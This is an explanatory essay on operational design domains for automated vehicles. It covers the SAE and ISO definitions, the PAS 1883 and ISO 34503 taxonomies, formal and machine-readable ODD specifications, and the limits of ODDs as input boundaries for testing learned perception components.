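# Operational design domains as the input boundary for verifying learned components

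## What an operational design domain is and why testing a learned component needs one

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions for which engineers design an automated system, such as the kinds of road, the weather, the light, the traffic and the speed. The term comes from automated driving, where hardly any system works everywhere. The *OpenODD Concept Paper* from ASAM, an industry standards association, contrasts a low-speed shuttle, whose ODD may be fixed urban routes with pedestrians and cyclists, with a motorway system, whose ODD may be four-lane divided motorways in dry weather only. Regulators, insurers and city councils can use ODDs to decide where a vehicle may run. Test engineers need an ODD to state which inputs a component trained from data has to handle.

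### Testing against a requirement

In requirements-based testing, an engineer derives each test from a written requirement that states the inputs it covers and the expected result. For example, a function that computes a safe following distance for a car might be required to accept a whole-number speed from 0 to 130 km/h and a road state of dry or wet, and to return the distance the car covers in two seconds if the road is dry or three seconds if it is wet. For any other input, it must return an error. At 90 km/h a car covers 25 metres a second, so the function should return 50 metres for a dry road and 75 for a wet one. The tester checks those results, then the speeds at the ends of the range (0 and 130) and just outside it (−1 and 131). The function has only 262 valid inputs, so the tester could run them all, but few would, because the code is a single multiplication and anyone who reads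 it can see that if it is right at 90 it is right at 91.

A neural network learns its behaviour from example images instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The formal input range of a network that finds pedestrians in camera images is just as easy to state. A full-HD colour image has 1920 × 1080 pixels, each with three colour values from 0 to 255. But that range holds 256^6,220,800 different images, a number with about fifteen million digits, and nearly all of them look like television static. The images that matter are the ones this camera will produce on the roads where the vehicle drives, and the data type does not distinguish them from the rest.

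The expected result is also harder to obtain. No formula gives it, so a person has to mark the pedestrians in each image. There is also no readable line of code that shows how the answer for one image relates to the answer for the next, so a correct answer on a photograph of a woman at a crossing at noon is much weaker evidence about the same woman at dusk than a correct answer from readable code at 90 km/h is about its answer at 91 km/h.

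An ODD adds the missing conditions to the requirement, which can now read "on streets with a limit of 30 km/h, without snowfall, detect every pedestrian within 40 metres". A test team can collect images that fit that description, and missing a pedestrian within that range is clearly a failure. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, said in its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* of September 2016 that a manufacturer needs a well-defined ODD to determine what the vehicle must be able to detect and respond to. The manufacturer derives those requirements from normal driving, from expected hazards such as other vehicles and pedestrians, and from events that could occur inside the domain, such as a passing ambulance or temporary roadworks. It then tests the vehicle against the ODD in simulation, on a track or on the road.

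The ODD describes streets and weather, but the network receives pixels. This leaves a gap, because the requirement bounds the pixels only indirectly, by bounding the streets.

### The SAE definition and its history

Most later work starts from the definition in J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers. J3016 defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a given driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". Its examples are restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. The list is open, since it begins with "including, but not limited to".

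An operational design domain (ODD) belongs to one system, not to a stretch of road. Each feature has exactly one ODD, which may include many variables, and the feature works as designed only when all of them meet the ODD's criteria. The manufacturer sets the limits, and SAE International notes that these limits may reflect revenue or risk management as well as what the technology can do.

"Designed" matters even more for testing. In the introduction to ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the international standard on ODDs with the number 34503, the ODD is instead the set of conditions within which the system "can perform" the driving task safely. Taken literally, that wording would make a failed test inside the ODD impossible, since any failure would only show that the conditions had been outside all along. SAE's "designed" leaves room for a system to fall short of its own domain, and tests exist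 to find that out. (The scope clause of the ISO standard has "designed to function" too, so the difference is probably loose drafting.)

The first edition of SAE International's J3016, published in January 2014, used the term "driving mode" rather than "operational design domain". SAE International now advises against "driving mode" as imprecise and too narrow. The US transport department's 2016 policy asked manufacturers to describe the specific domains in which a system is designed to operate properly, with road types, speed range, weather and daylight as examples. DGITM's *First principles for the definition of the ODD* (2022), from the French transport ministry, quotes that wording and traces the 2018 edition of J3016 to it. This is plausible, since both texts use the phrase "including but not limited to", but the influence may have run both ways, because SAE International issued a revision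 of J3016 on 30 September 2016, the same month as the US policy.

ISO published the 2021 text jointly with SAE as PAS 22736, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, which describes the two versions as technically equivalent. ISO's catalogue has marked the current text "to be revised" since June 2023, and the German standards institute lists an ISO/SAE project, begun in August 2023, for a successor technical specification under the same number. The catalogues show no new edition yet, so the 2021 definition is still current.

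J3016 defines levels of driving automation from 0 to 5, of which only Levels 3 to 5 are relevant here. At these levels, an automated driving system (ADS), made up of hardware and software, performs the whole driving task on a sustained basis. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system can bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, without help. A Level 5 system has no ODD limit and can drive wherever a typically skilled person reasonably could, though it may still pull over in a white-out snowstorm.

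A system's automation level is a poor guide to how hard the driving is, because the difficulty depends on the operating conditions, which the ODD specifies. Shuttles on enclosed airport tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, yet SAE International considers a Level 3 system on open roads in mixed traffic and bad weather more technologically demanding.

### A shuttle in a town where it sometimes snows

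ISO's standard adds three terms to the ODD. Suppose a town where snow falls on about ten days a year buys a driverless Level 4 shuttle for its centre.

An operational domain is any set of operating conditions, such as those of a real district, a region or a simulated test world. The shuttle's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions its manufacturer designed it for, for example streets with a 30 km/h limit, by day or night, in dry weather or rain, with no snowfall. The target operational domain (TOD) is the set of conditions where the shuttle will be deployed, in this case the town centre all year round, including snow days. The current operational domain (COD) is the set of conditions around the vehicle at this moment. On a January morning, that might be a street by the station with light traffic and the first flakes of snow. The COD is still inside the TOD but no longer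 inside the ODD. This is an ODD exit, and the shuttle should head for a minimal risk condition.

In practice, it can be unclear when a vehicle has left its ODD. SAE's document describes a Level 3 motorway feature whose ODD requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the feature drives on, using its map or following the car ahead. When they later fade for longer, it prompts the human to take over. According to SAE International, such a transient change need not count as an ODD exit, because the ADS determines when conditions call for a fallback. This is sensible engineering, but it makes the boundary of the ODD depend partly on the software under test. ISO allows a cleaner arrangement, where the manufacturer writes the allowance into the ODD itself, for example "up to 2 min of heavy rainfall".

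The ISO standard appears to contradict itself on how the TOD relates to the ODD. Clause 5 first describes the TOD as "often" a superset of the ODD, and adds that in all practical cases an ODD definition will not be exhaustive enough to cover everything that occurs in a TOD. A few lines later, it describes the ODD of any system operating within a TOD as "in general" a superset of that TOD. The clause then states that either can be the superset, depending on design and requirements.

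The first reading is right if the TOD describes a place. The town has snow, which the shuttle's ODD excludes, and the operator needs a plan for every such situation, such as suspending the service or stopping safely when snow begins. If the TOD is instead a requirement in a tender, the second reading is right, and a council that asks for year-round service should reject any shuttle whose ODD leaves out snow. Often neither set contains the other, since the same shuttle may be able to handle steep hills that a flat town lacks.

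The remark about exhaustiveness holds under both readings. A council and a manufacturer can compare their documents attribute by attribute (an attribute is one named condition, such as snowfall, with its permitted values) and find that the ODD covers the TOD for every attribute. The real town will still contain things that neither document lists, such as a carnival float.

### Scenarios and operational design conditions

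People often confuse ODDs with scenarios, which add events to the conditions an ODD specifies. The shuttle's ODD includes a 30 km/h street in rain. In one scenario on that street, a child runs out from behind a parked van when the shuttle is 15 metres away. ISO treats the ODD as an input to scenario design. The test team picks part of the domain and adds the behaviour of other road users, with its events and triggers, to create a test case. The standard recommends testing scenarios inside the ODD, on its boundary and outside it. A test outside the ODD might check that the system does not engage.

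DGITM considered putting the hazards into the ODD so that there would be one document. In its "pure" form, this ODD would be the envelope of all the traffic hazards that a system handles without unacceptable damage, which nobody could write down before analyzing the scenarios in detail. The ministry's main objection concerns responsibility. If some hazards were inside the ODD and others outside, the car would be highly automated for the first group and only partially automated for the second, and a driver would have to know which hazards were in which group. The list would also reveal what the system can detect, which manufacturers guard as a trade secret. DGITM therefore leaves hazards and responses to the scenarios, but concedes that the separation is imperfect. The ODD descriptors still include visibility, which directly affects what the system can detect, and traffic density, which is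 roughly a measure of how often hazards arise.

A wider notion, operational design conditions, adds the state of the vehicle and of the people in it. ISO treats it in an informative annex, and China has a national standard for it, GB/T 45312-2025. OpenODC's *Open Platform for Automated Driving Operational Design Conditions*, an open-source project that has transcribed the standard into machine-readable form, counts 144 elements in seven categories. Five describe the ODD (road, infrastructure, weather and so on), one describes the driver and passengers, and one describes the vehicle. The vehicle category matters for a pedestrian detector because mud on the lens changes every image the network receives without changing the street or the ODD.

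### Shakeri's objection

In *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, Shakeri (2024) objects that SAE's definition of an ODD leaves "operating condition" and "restriction" undefined and doesn't relate the ODD to the operational domain in which vehicles actually move. Other researchers have tried to fill these gaps with their own terms, such as "situation" and "operational world model", often without defining those either. Shakeri uses some basic set theory to address the problem.

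Let A₁, …, Aₙ be the attributes of the surroundings, and let D₁, …, Dₙ be the sets of values each can take. The operational domain is then every combination of values:

OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

An ODD specification is a finite collection of statements, each comparing one attribute with a value, joined by "and" and "not". The ODD is the subset of OD that makes the specification true. The COD is the single combination that holds at the vehicle's present time and place, and monitoring the ODD means checking whether the specification is true of it:

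COD ∈ ODD ⇔ Spec(COD) = true

Shakeri's example is a motorway system, but the same method applies to the shuttle. With two attributes, road type (town street, rural road, motorway) and snowfall (yes, no), the operational domain has six elements. The specification "road type = town street and snowfall = no" selects one of them. The January morning is the element (town street, yes), which fails the check.

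On Shakeri's account, what ISO calls an ODD taxonomy is a taxonomy of the operational domain (OD), because the attributes are there for every vehicle and only the selection belongs to a particular one. This clears up a real confusion, and it seems correct as an objection to SAE's text. It makes the relation between ODD and OD exact, but the relation between the OD and the actual street remains as loose as before, because someone must still choose the attributes. Shakeri observes that one standard may count the type of asphalt as relevant while another omits it as too fine a detail. If nobody lists smoke, it is not in the OD at all, and a smoke-filled street passes the check as long as the listed attributes have permitted values. The paper openly accepts this consequence as a "permissive assumption" that all values of an unmentioned attribute are permitted, and it leaves measurement error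 to later work.

### The argument in five premises

A learned component is any part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. The argument for bounding its inputs with an operational design domain (ODD) is that good test results inside the domain then justify relying on the component wherever the system operates. This argument depends on five premises, and its conclusion does not follow if any of them is false.

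1. Engineers can list the operating conditions that matter. SAE's open-ended definition does not promise this, and ISO's clause 5 comes close to denying it.
2. The list fixes a definite boundary, so that any two competent people, or a person and a machine, would agree whether a given street on a given morning is inside.
3. The boundary fixes which inputs the network can receive. For the shuttle, this means that "30 km/h streets without snowfall" determines a set of images, and that the images used in training and testing represent that set.
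4. A feasible number of tests can cover the inside of the domain well enough to support a claim about the inputs that nobody tested.
5. The system can detect an ODD exit, and can do so early enough to reach a minimal risk condition before it has to rely on the network under conditions for which no one has tested it.

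## The lists of operating conditions in PAS 1883 and ISO 34503

Several organisations have published taxonomies, ordered lists of attributes from which anyone can compose an ODD, so manufacturers do not have to list the relevant operating conditions from scratch. Khastgir (2020) wrote the British taxonomy, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*. BSI, the British standards body, issued it as PAS 1883, a "publicly available specification", which takes less time to produce than a full British Standard. ISO later drew on it for ISO 34503.

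### Three classes and a branch of each

Both documents divide operating conditions into the same three top-level classes. Scenery is everything with a fixed location, such as roads, junctions and traffic lights. Under ISO 34503 this includes a lifting bridge, because the bridge stays in one place even though its deck moves. Environmental conditions are weather, airborne particles and light, plus radio and satellite connectivity. Dynamic elements are the traffic and the automated vehicle itself.

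Khastgir divides scenery into zones, drivable area, junctions, special structures such as tunnels, fixed structures such as buildings, and temporary structures such as roadworks. Drivable area has six parts, including the surface, which has a material, possible damage such as potholes, and a condition. The possible conditions are ice, flooding, mirage, snow, standing water, wetness, and contamination with something like leaves or oil. These conditions have no subdivisions, so snow depth is not included.

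Even a list of conditions is useful to the maker of the town shuttle, whose ODD excludes snowfall. The taxonomy puts falling snow under weather and snow on the ground under scenery, so an ODD that excludes only snowfall still allows the shuttle to drive on a snow-covered street once the storm has passed. An engineer who works through the list will reach the entry for snow on the ground and have to decide whether to exclude that too.

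The environmental conditions include weather, under which rainfall is specified by its intensity in millimetres per hour. Khastgir also suggests recording the type of rain, because a convective shower starts faster and varies more from street to street than rain from a large weather front, and has a different mix of drop sizes.

The dynamic branch is much shorter. It covers traffic density, volume, flow rate, types of agent, and whether special vehicles such as ambulances are present. The types of agent must include animals and "vulnerable road users", which include pedestrians, cyclists, horse riders, motorcyclists and people on mobility scooters. Khastgir does not subdivide these further, so the list does not distinguish a child from an adult or one person from a crowd. It also gives no unit for density. This is probably the most important branch for a network that detects pedestrians,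 but it has less detail than the one for roundabouts.

### Units and thresholds

PAS 1883 is most precise about weather and light.

| Condition | Measure | Grades in PAS 1883:2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | Intensity in mm/h, with the averaging time and area | Light below 2.5; moderate 2.5 to 7.6; heavy 7.6 to 50; violent 50 to 100; cloudburst above 100 |
| Snowfall | How far a person can see when snow alone limits the view | Light above 1 km; moderate 0.5 to 1 km; heavy below 0.5 km |
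| Light | Ambient illuminance in lux (lx) | Day above 2000; low ambient light 1 to 2000; night below 1 |
| Fog | Meteorological optical range in metres | None |
| Wind | Mean speed in m/s, preferably over 2 to 10 minutes, and the peak 3-second mean as the gust | Beaufort scale, from calm (up to 0.2) to hurricane force (32.7 and above) |

The rain and wind grades are optional, and a manufacturer may choose other bands. But anyone who gives a rain intensity must also state the period and area over which it is averaged, because rain can change within seconds and tens of metres.

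Suppose a shower drops 1 mm of rain on the shuttle's street in one minute and the rest of the hour is dry. Over that minute the intensity is 60 mm/h, which is violent rain. Over ten minutes it is 6 mm/h, or moderate rain, and over the hour it is 1 mm/h, or light rain. An ODD limit of 10 mm/h would exclude the shower on the first reading and admit it on the other two. (One of the examples in Khastgir's annex has exactly this limit, with neither a time nor an area.)

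Averaging over an area has the same effect. A weather radar gives one value for each pixel of its map, and a pixel might be a kilometre across. If a 60 mm/h shower covers a tenth of the pixel and the rest is dry, the radar value is 6 mm/h. A test team that uses such data to label its camera images will label some images of violent rain "moderate", and may overestimate how thoroughly it has tested moderate rain. A gauge on the street that reports every minute gives a value much closer to the rain in the images.

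Khastgir grades snow by how far a person can see, not by snowfall rate, explaining that meaningful rates are hard to define, partly because the harm may depend more on how fast snow builds up on surfaces. The boundary between light and moderate snow is a visibility of one kilometre, but on most town streets buildings block the view well before that. The grade would have to come from somewhere with an open view, such as an airfield, where the snow may be different. It also applies only where snow alone limits the view, so snow mixed with fog has no grade.

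For fog, the measure is the meteorological optical range (MOR), the distance over which the light in a beam from a standard lamp falls to 5% of its original strength. In even fog, the share of light that survives a distance *d* is

0.05^(*d* / MOR)

The shuttle has to detect pedestrians at 40 metres. With a meteorological optical range (MOR) of 100 metres, about 30% of the light from a pedestrian at that distance reaches the camera without being scattered or absorbed. With an MOR of 50 metres, about 9% does. An engineer can therefore use the MOR to calculate the expected loss of contrast and choose test images to match.

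The same visibility figure is a poor guide to how fog affects the vehicle's other sensors. A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return, so its light crosses the fog twice. Even if fog weakened the laser exactly as much as it weakens visible light, only 9% would survive the round trip to a pedestrian at 40 metres in the thinner of the two fogs. Most lidars use infrared light, which fog, dust and smoke each weaken by different amounts. Automotive radar uses waves a few millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a typical fog droplet, and fog barely affects it. Khastgir acknowledges that visibility applies directly only to sensors that work at the wavelengths people see, and that the loss at any other wavelength depends on the amount of material in the air, its composition and the size of its particles. An ODD limit of "visibility above 100 metres" therefore gives some information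 about the camera's images but very little about the radar's or lidar's data.

The light thresholds are based on illuminance, which measures the amount of light falling on a surface, whatever its direction. A low sun straight ahead can therefore blind the camera on a street that easily counts as "day", so Khastgir adds the sun's elevation and its position relative to the vehicle. The middle band, "low ambient light", is also very wide, running from 1 to 2000 lx. A manufacturer that includes it in an ODD commits to both a gloomy winter afternoon and a lamplit street at ten in the evening, which are very different tasks for a pedestrian detector.

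### From the British document to the international one

ISO kept the three classes and most of the branches, and made the list less British. Khastgir's A-roads and B-roads became radial and distributor roads with no national label, and anyone who uses a local name for a road type must now define it. The new entries include ports and freight distribution centres as zones, blurred lane markings, snowbanks as road edges, the language on a sign, and air temperature, which PAS 1883 had mentioned only in a note as something a manufacturer might consider. (ISO also lists eight types of drivable area. Khastgir announces five and then lists seven.)

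ISO 34503 also requires more of its users than PAS 1883 does. PAS 1883 lets users add attributes but advises against additions that conflict with existing ones. ISO 34503 requires them to put each new attribute in the right place in the hierarchy and justify it. They must also supply an objective measurement for every attribute they specify, whether new or already listed. Neither document gives a unit for slope, for example, so users following the ISO rule must supply a measurement themselves and cannot write only "up-slope: yes".

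Elsewhere, ISO relaxed the wording. Many of Khastgir's classifications use "shall", which marks a requirement in a standard, while ISO's versions often use "should at least", which marks a recommendation. Both documents have a rule that an ODD which names a high-level attribute includes everything the taxonomy lists beneath it, so "rainfall" alone includes a cloudburst. If a system can handle only light rain, the ISO draft (2022) required the ODD to go down to that level of detail ("shall"), but the published text only recommends it ("should"). The rule about high-level attributes is still compulsory, so if a manufacturer ignores the recommendation and lists only "rainfall", the ODD includes cloudbursts that the system can't handle.

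With an international standard in place, BSI turned its own document into a companion to it. BSI released the new version, PAS 1883:2025, on 13 March 2025. BSI's *Operational design domain. Implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023. Guide* (2025) is, as its title suggests, guidance on applying the ISO standard and no longer a rival taxonomy. BSI removed what ISO had superseded and added examples and more detail on the grammar of an ODD. The consultation draft, BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, promised detailed examples of how to describe wind and rain in space and time, and extra attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users. Those are two of the places where the 2020 text was thinnest or hardest to apply. (The draft's scope also both includes and excludes the format of an ODD definition, apparently because the exclusions came over unchanged from 2020.)

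American lists group the same conditions differently. NHTSA's 2018 framework for testing automated driving systems has six top-level categories: physical infrastructure, operational constraints, objects, connectivity, environmental conditions and zones. Hawkins notes in *Defining the operating environment*, a University of York guide, that the framework is based on a review of more than 50 sources and allows for other ways of arranging the elements. In April 2020, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, published a lexicon intended as a common vocabulary for manufacturers and transport authorities (AVSC, 2020). It has seven headings, including one for road surface conditions and one for roadside objects that are not static.

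The bigger difference is in the method. AVSC starts with the actual road network, describes its fixed features, identifies the constraints on operating there, and finishes with a written narrative. This suits a shuttle on a fixed route, because someone who walks the route can find things that no general list contains. It is less useful for a motorway system that may be used at any of thousands of junctions.

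Having so many lists has become a nuisance. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) mentions work by Mendiboure and colleagues, who compared several taxonomies and merged them into one.

### What the lists leave out

Neither PAS 1883 nor ISO 34503 is presented as a complete list of operating conditions. ISO expects no practical ODD definition to cover everything that occurs in the place of deployment. Khastgir calls PAS 1883 a minimum taxonomy and describes its environmental attributes as "many of those with the highest expected impact". For testing, the important question is how much harm the omissions cause.

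Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, argue that omissions from a list of operating conditions do more damage when a component learns from data. Training data replaces much of the design that would normally link a requirement to its test, so validation has to ensure at least that the training data and the tests cover all relevant operating conditions. If the team plans both from the same list, nobody collects images of a missing condition for training or for the test that would have exposed the problem.

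They then list factors they have met in their own projects, which go far beyond geography and weather. They include road friction, camber and air density under terrain, and vibration and electromagnetic interference under environment. They also want an ODD to cover social norms, the informal signals drivers and pedestrians use to negotiate who goes first, how up to date the map is, and whether temporary rules apply, such as those for a hurricane evacuation. Moving to another region can introduce blue stop signs and traffic lights mounted sideways. A separate list of objects, which may or may not matter in a given ODD, includes street festivals, funeral processions, draft animals and low-flying aircraft. PAS 1883 has no entry for social norms or for the age of a map.

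Rarity is a weak reason for leaving such things out because, as Koopman and Fratrik point out, unlikely events happen often across a large fleet. If a car meets a condition once in a million kilometres, a fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive 200 kilometres a day will meet it about twice a day, though a single shuttle might never meet it.

An ODD can list every relevant condition and still lack detail about how they combine. Koopman and Fratrik's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) for Autonomous Systems* (2019), a web version of part of their list, is illustrated with Canton Avenue in Pittsburgh, unofficially the steepest street in the world. Its top half is cobbled, and cars slide down it in winter. PAS 1883 has an entry for each of these conditions: up-slope, segmented surface and icy. But an ODD could mark all three simply as "yes", and a test team could then cover them by testing ice on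 a flat road, cobbles in summer and a gentle dry hill, without ever testing them together. Khastgir advises developers to consider combinations of weather attributes, such as heavy rain with a strong breeze. Koopman and Fratrik go further and warn that some combinations will be dangerous even when engineers have dealt with each factor separately.

They also expect their own list to be incomplete, even though it is long and both have long experience of autonomous vehicles. The web version ends by asking readers whether anything is missing, and one reader promptly suggested a threat assessment for malicious exploitation. The full paper does mention attacks, under fault responses, so the topic was missing from the web version but not entirely from the paper.

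Hawkins finds it reassuring that the NHTSA framework, a University of Waterloo ontology and Koopman and Fratrik's list overlap so much, but accepts that none of them can guarantee completeness. The overlap is weaker evidence of completeness than it looks. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and checking what share of the next catch is marked. The same method can estimate how many factors two lists miss. Suppose one team lists 100 factors, another lists 80, and 60 appear on both. The second team found 60% of the first team's factors, so it presumably found about 60% of all factors, which puts the total at roughly 133. The two lists together contain 120 factors, so about 13 are missing.

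That estimate holds only if the teams worked independently and every factor was equally easy to find. The NHTSA and Waterloo lists both draw on literature reviews, so they probably share many sources. The conditions that every team misses are the rare, odd ones. Both problems lower the estimate, so a large overlap makes the lists look more complete than they are.

### A condition nobody listed

Defenders of the standards can reasonably reply that users can add missing attributes, and that ISO 34503 has rules for doing so. They can also argue that no list of conditions could cover everything, because there are endless ways to describe a street. Completeness therefore has to be defined relative to a chosen list, and an engineer can check completeness in that sense.

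If a shop on the shuttle's route installs a mirrored front, the network detects pedestrians' reflections as extra people who seem to be standing inside the shop or walking towards the road. PAS 1883 lists "buildings" under fixed road structures but doesn't subdivide the entry. The shuttle runs in a town centre, so its ODD has to include buildings. The mirrored front doesn't change the value of any attribute, so the street's description under PAS 1883 stays the same.

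The team's test records also look complete. They have images with buildings, in rain and in dry weather, by day and by night. The records cover every item on the list, but that doesn't show whether the network has ever seen a mirrored wall.

The fallback to a minimal risk condition does not help either. The mirror leaves every listed attribute within bounds, so a vehicle that checks only those attributes detects no ODD exit. (Whether an unlisted condition counts as inside or outside the ODD depends on the rules for inclusion and exclusion, but a system needs some way to notice the mirror before either rule can have any effect.)

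Once the shuttle has braked hard for a reflection and a passenger has fallen, the process for adding attributes works well. The manufacturer adds "reflective façade" under "buildings", justifies it with the incident report, chooses a measure such as the share of light the surface reflects, collects images and tests again. If the manufacturer shares the new attribute, others can test for reflective façades before any of their own passengers fall. Koopman and Fratrik say the main purpose of their list is to keep companies from being surprised by factors that others already know about.

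This arguably overstates the problem, because a team that films the whole route for training data will record the mirrored shop whether or not anyone has a word for it. The same is true of anything common enough to appear in the recordings, which is a good reason to collect data on the actual route. A list is needed for the conditions missing from the recordings, because someone has to know about them to look for them. Neither the recordings nor a list will reveal a mirror installed after the filming.

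So the first premise is true and useful if it means that engineers can list the conditions already known to matter, but false if it means that they can list every condition that could make the network fail. The conclusion must therefore be narrower. Good test results support relying on the network under the listed conditions only if the unlisted ones are harmless or rare, and the list contains no evidence that they are.

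Manufacturers seem to find the standard list too short in practice. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026), a study from Volkswagen and the L3S research centre in Hanover, tests whether general-purpose AI models can recognise ODD conditions in photographs. For its categories, the study extends part of ISO 34503 with concepts from the development of automated driving systems. The resulting list has 232 concepts, even without moving things such as pedestrians and vehicles. Only 12 are weather conditions. Another 42 are what Ünal and colleagues call trigger conditions, such as a sign that has become hard to read. Many sign conditions of this kind describe how the sign looks to a camera, which an inventory of roads and weather tends to miss. ISO 34503 lets stakeholders define the quality of signs, but leaves them to decide what that means.

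### Giving every attribute the same weight

Khastgir and ISO both treat all attributes as equally important. This makes sense for a general taxonomy because an attribute's importance depends on the system. Loss of a satellite signal may stop a shuttle that needs it to find its position but have no effect on one that navigates by lidar. Any ranking would be wrong for some systems, and manufacturers could use a low rank as an excuse to skip an attribute. Even so, both documents single out environmental conditions because they affect everything from perception to braking, and Khastgir calls them one of the biggest challenges to deployment.

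The rule becomes a problem when someone uses the taxonomy to plan tests or measure how complete they are. PAS 1883 has five kinds of roundabout, each with or without traffic signals, which makes ten entries. It requires only two types of traffic agent, vulnerable road users and animals. A score that counts every entry equally would give roundabouts five times the weight of traffic agents, so a team could raise its score much faster by filming mini-roundabouts than by filming children. The number of entries reflects how finely road engineers classify junctions, not where a pedestrian detector is likely to fail.

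The weight given to each condition has to come from outside the lists, from how often the condition occurs, how much it degrades the network and how bad the result would be. Koopman and Fratrik include part of this in the ODD itself, as the expected distribution of conditions with a note of which ones are rare but still in scope. Hawkins suggests starting with a coarse description and adding detail where it affects the vehicle, for example where experience shows that a camera is sensitive to a certain kind of light. This makes the list fit the system better, but the final list then depends on test results, so the team cannot finish the ODD before testing.

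### The lists in practice

Published ODDs can be far less detailed than the taxonomies allow. Slides that Shakeri presented at the German Aerospace Center in April 2024 summarise the conditions for Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a motorway system. They include at least two lanes, visible lane markings, no tunnels and a speed of up to 60 km/h. The system hands control back to the driver in "heavy rain", among other conditions, but the summary gives no rainfall rate. PAS 1883 defines heavy rain as 7.6 to 50 mm/h, a more than sixfold range. The term is probably enough for a driver, but an engineer choosing test images needs more detail.

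Hillen, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the landscape of operational design domains*, found this conflict across the field. They conducted a mapping study, which surveys existing research to show what it covers and where it has gaps. They collected industry's needs from standards and company reports, matched research methods to them, and arranged the results by stage of engineering development. They consider one description insufficient for every use of an ODD because the uses have such different requirements. A single document therefore probably can't serve the regulator, the city council and the test team alike. Several descriptions of one domain can work, but someone has to keep them consistent.

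They also found that there are few established methods, and that some safety engineers do not know how to write a good ODD description or fit the work into their processes. The standards leave the level of detail to the user. According to *ODD Change Management*, from Fraunhofer IESE, the German institute where several members of the team work, no guidance exists for choosing it. If the description has too little detail, an entry such as "up-slope: yes" covers even a street as steep as Canton Avenue. Hawkins warns that too much detail makes the description too large to work with.

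Hillen and colleagues identify another gap, the lack of methods for managing changes to an ODD. This matters because the standards deal with incompleteness mainly by allowing attributes to be added later. When the shuttle's manufacturer adds "reflective façade", none of its existing images has a label for it. Someone must search the whole collection for images that contain reflective façades and check whether the earlier test results still support the claims based on them.

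## How a domain is written down and checked by machine

The second premise is that any two competent readers, human or machine, would agree on the boundary the list sets. A taxonomy alone is not enough for that because it contains only the attributes. Someone still has to state which values are inside the ODD and which are outside, and the definition format is the set of rules for writing those statements.

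### Inclusions, exclusions and conditions

Clause 12 of ISO 34503 sets out a format for writing an ODD as a set of statements that include a condition, exclude one, or make one depend on another. The clause also covers how to combine statements and how to keep the boundaries objective. The format is for people, and ASAM describes it as a high-level one for regulators and "non-coders".

For the town shuttle, "streets with a limit of 30 km/h" is an inclusion and "snowfall" is an exclusion. In ISO's example of a conditional statement, a system may drive at up to 70 km/h when there is no rain but only 40 km/h when it is raining. An objective boundary uses a number and a unit instead of a phrase like "heavy rain".

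Conditional statements are the main reason a checklist is not enough. The annex of BSI's *PAS 1883:2020*, the British taxonomy that Khastgir wrote, describes the same imaginary system twice, once as a table and once as text. The table has "Yes" beside motorways, while the text allows them only when it is not raining. A motorway in rainfall is therefore inside the ODD according to the table and outside it according to the text. BSI introduces the two versions with a warning that tables may fail to capture such dependencies.

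The two versions also differ on "other special purpose lane", which the table marks "No" and the text does not mention. BSI does not point out this difference. Whether it changes the ODD depends on how the reader treats a condition that the text omits.

### Mistakes in the published examples

The same annex includes a real case, the Capri project's off-road trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. BSI's table allows snow on the ground and standing water in "small depths only", while the text version allows snow and standing water without limit. Suppose 30 cm of rainwater has collected in a dip in the path. This counts as standing water, since BSI reserves "flooded" for places where water arrives faster than the drains can remove it. The table presumably excludes the dip, but the text allows it.

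Even the table doesn't set an exact boundary, because it gives no number for "small", which one engineer might take to mean 2 cm and another 10 cm. Many other entries, including those for lane markings, cycle lanes and signs, are "Not applicable" rather than "Yes" or "No". For cycle lanes, that could mean that the park has none, or that the vehicle can ignore them. If someone paints a cycle lane on the path, the path is outside the ODD under the first reading but still inside it under the second.

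In the imaginary system's ODD, the table allows curves "up to 1/500 m (radius of curvature)", and the text allows a radius of curvature below 1/500 m. Read literally, this admits only curves with a radius of about 2 mm or less. The intended quantity is almost certainly curvature, which is one divided by the radius. A curvature of up to 1/500 per metre means a radius of at least 500 metres, which is a gentle bend on a fast road.

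A road engineer would correct this without noticing, but a computer would compare a bend's radius of 800 metres with 0.002 metres and place that bend, like every other, outside the domain. That error is at least safe, since the vehicle would not drive. Correcting the number but keeping the "less than" sign would be worse, because the rule would become "radius below 500 metres", which admits hairpins and excludes the gentle bends the system was designed for.

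BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025), the guide to the international standard, has replaced this edition, so nobody should be copying these examples now. But a machine-readable format does not prevent such slips. ASAM's concept paper for OpenODD, a working draft, shows most of its examples in two proposed notations. In one example, "too cold" means below 20 °C in the first notation and below −20 °C in the second. In another, the first notation requires traffic to drive on the left and the second rules it out. A program could apply either version but could not determine which one the author meant.

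### Conditions that the definition does not mention

An ODD definition can be restrictive, admitting only the conditions it names, or permissive, admitting every condition in the taxonomy that it does not exclude. A blank definition therefore admits nothing in the restrictive mode and the whole taxonomy in the permissive mode. ASAM lets authors choose a mode for the definition as a whole and still include or exclude single conditions by name.

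As long as the taxonomy stays fixed, the choice between a restrictive and a permissive definition is mostly a matter of convenience. In the earlier example of three road types, each with or without snowfall, a restrictive author writes "allow town streets, allow no snowfall", and a permissive author writes "exclude rural roads, exclude motorways, exclude snowfall". Both definitions select only town streets without snowfall.

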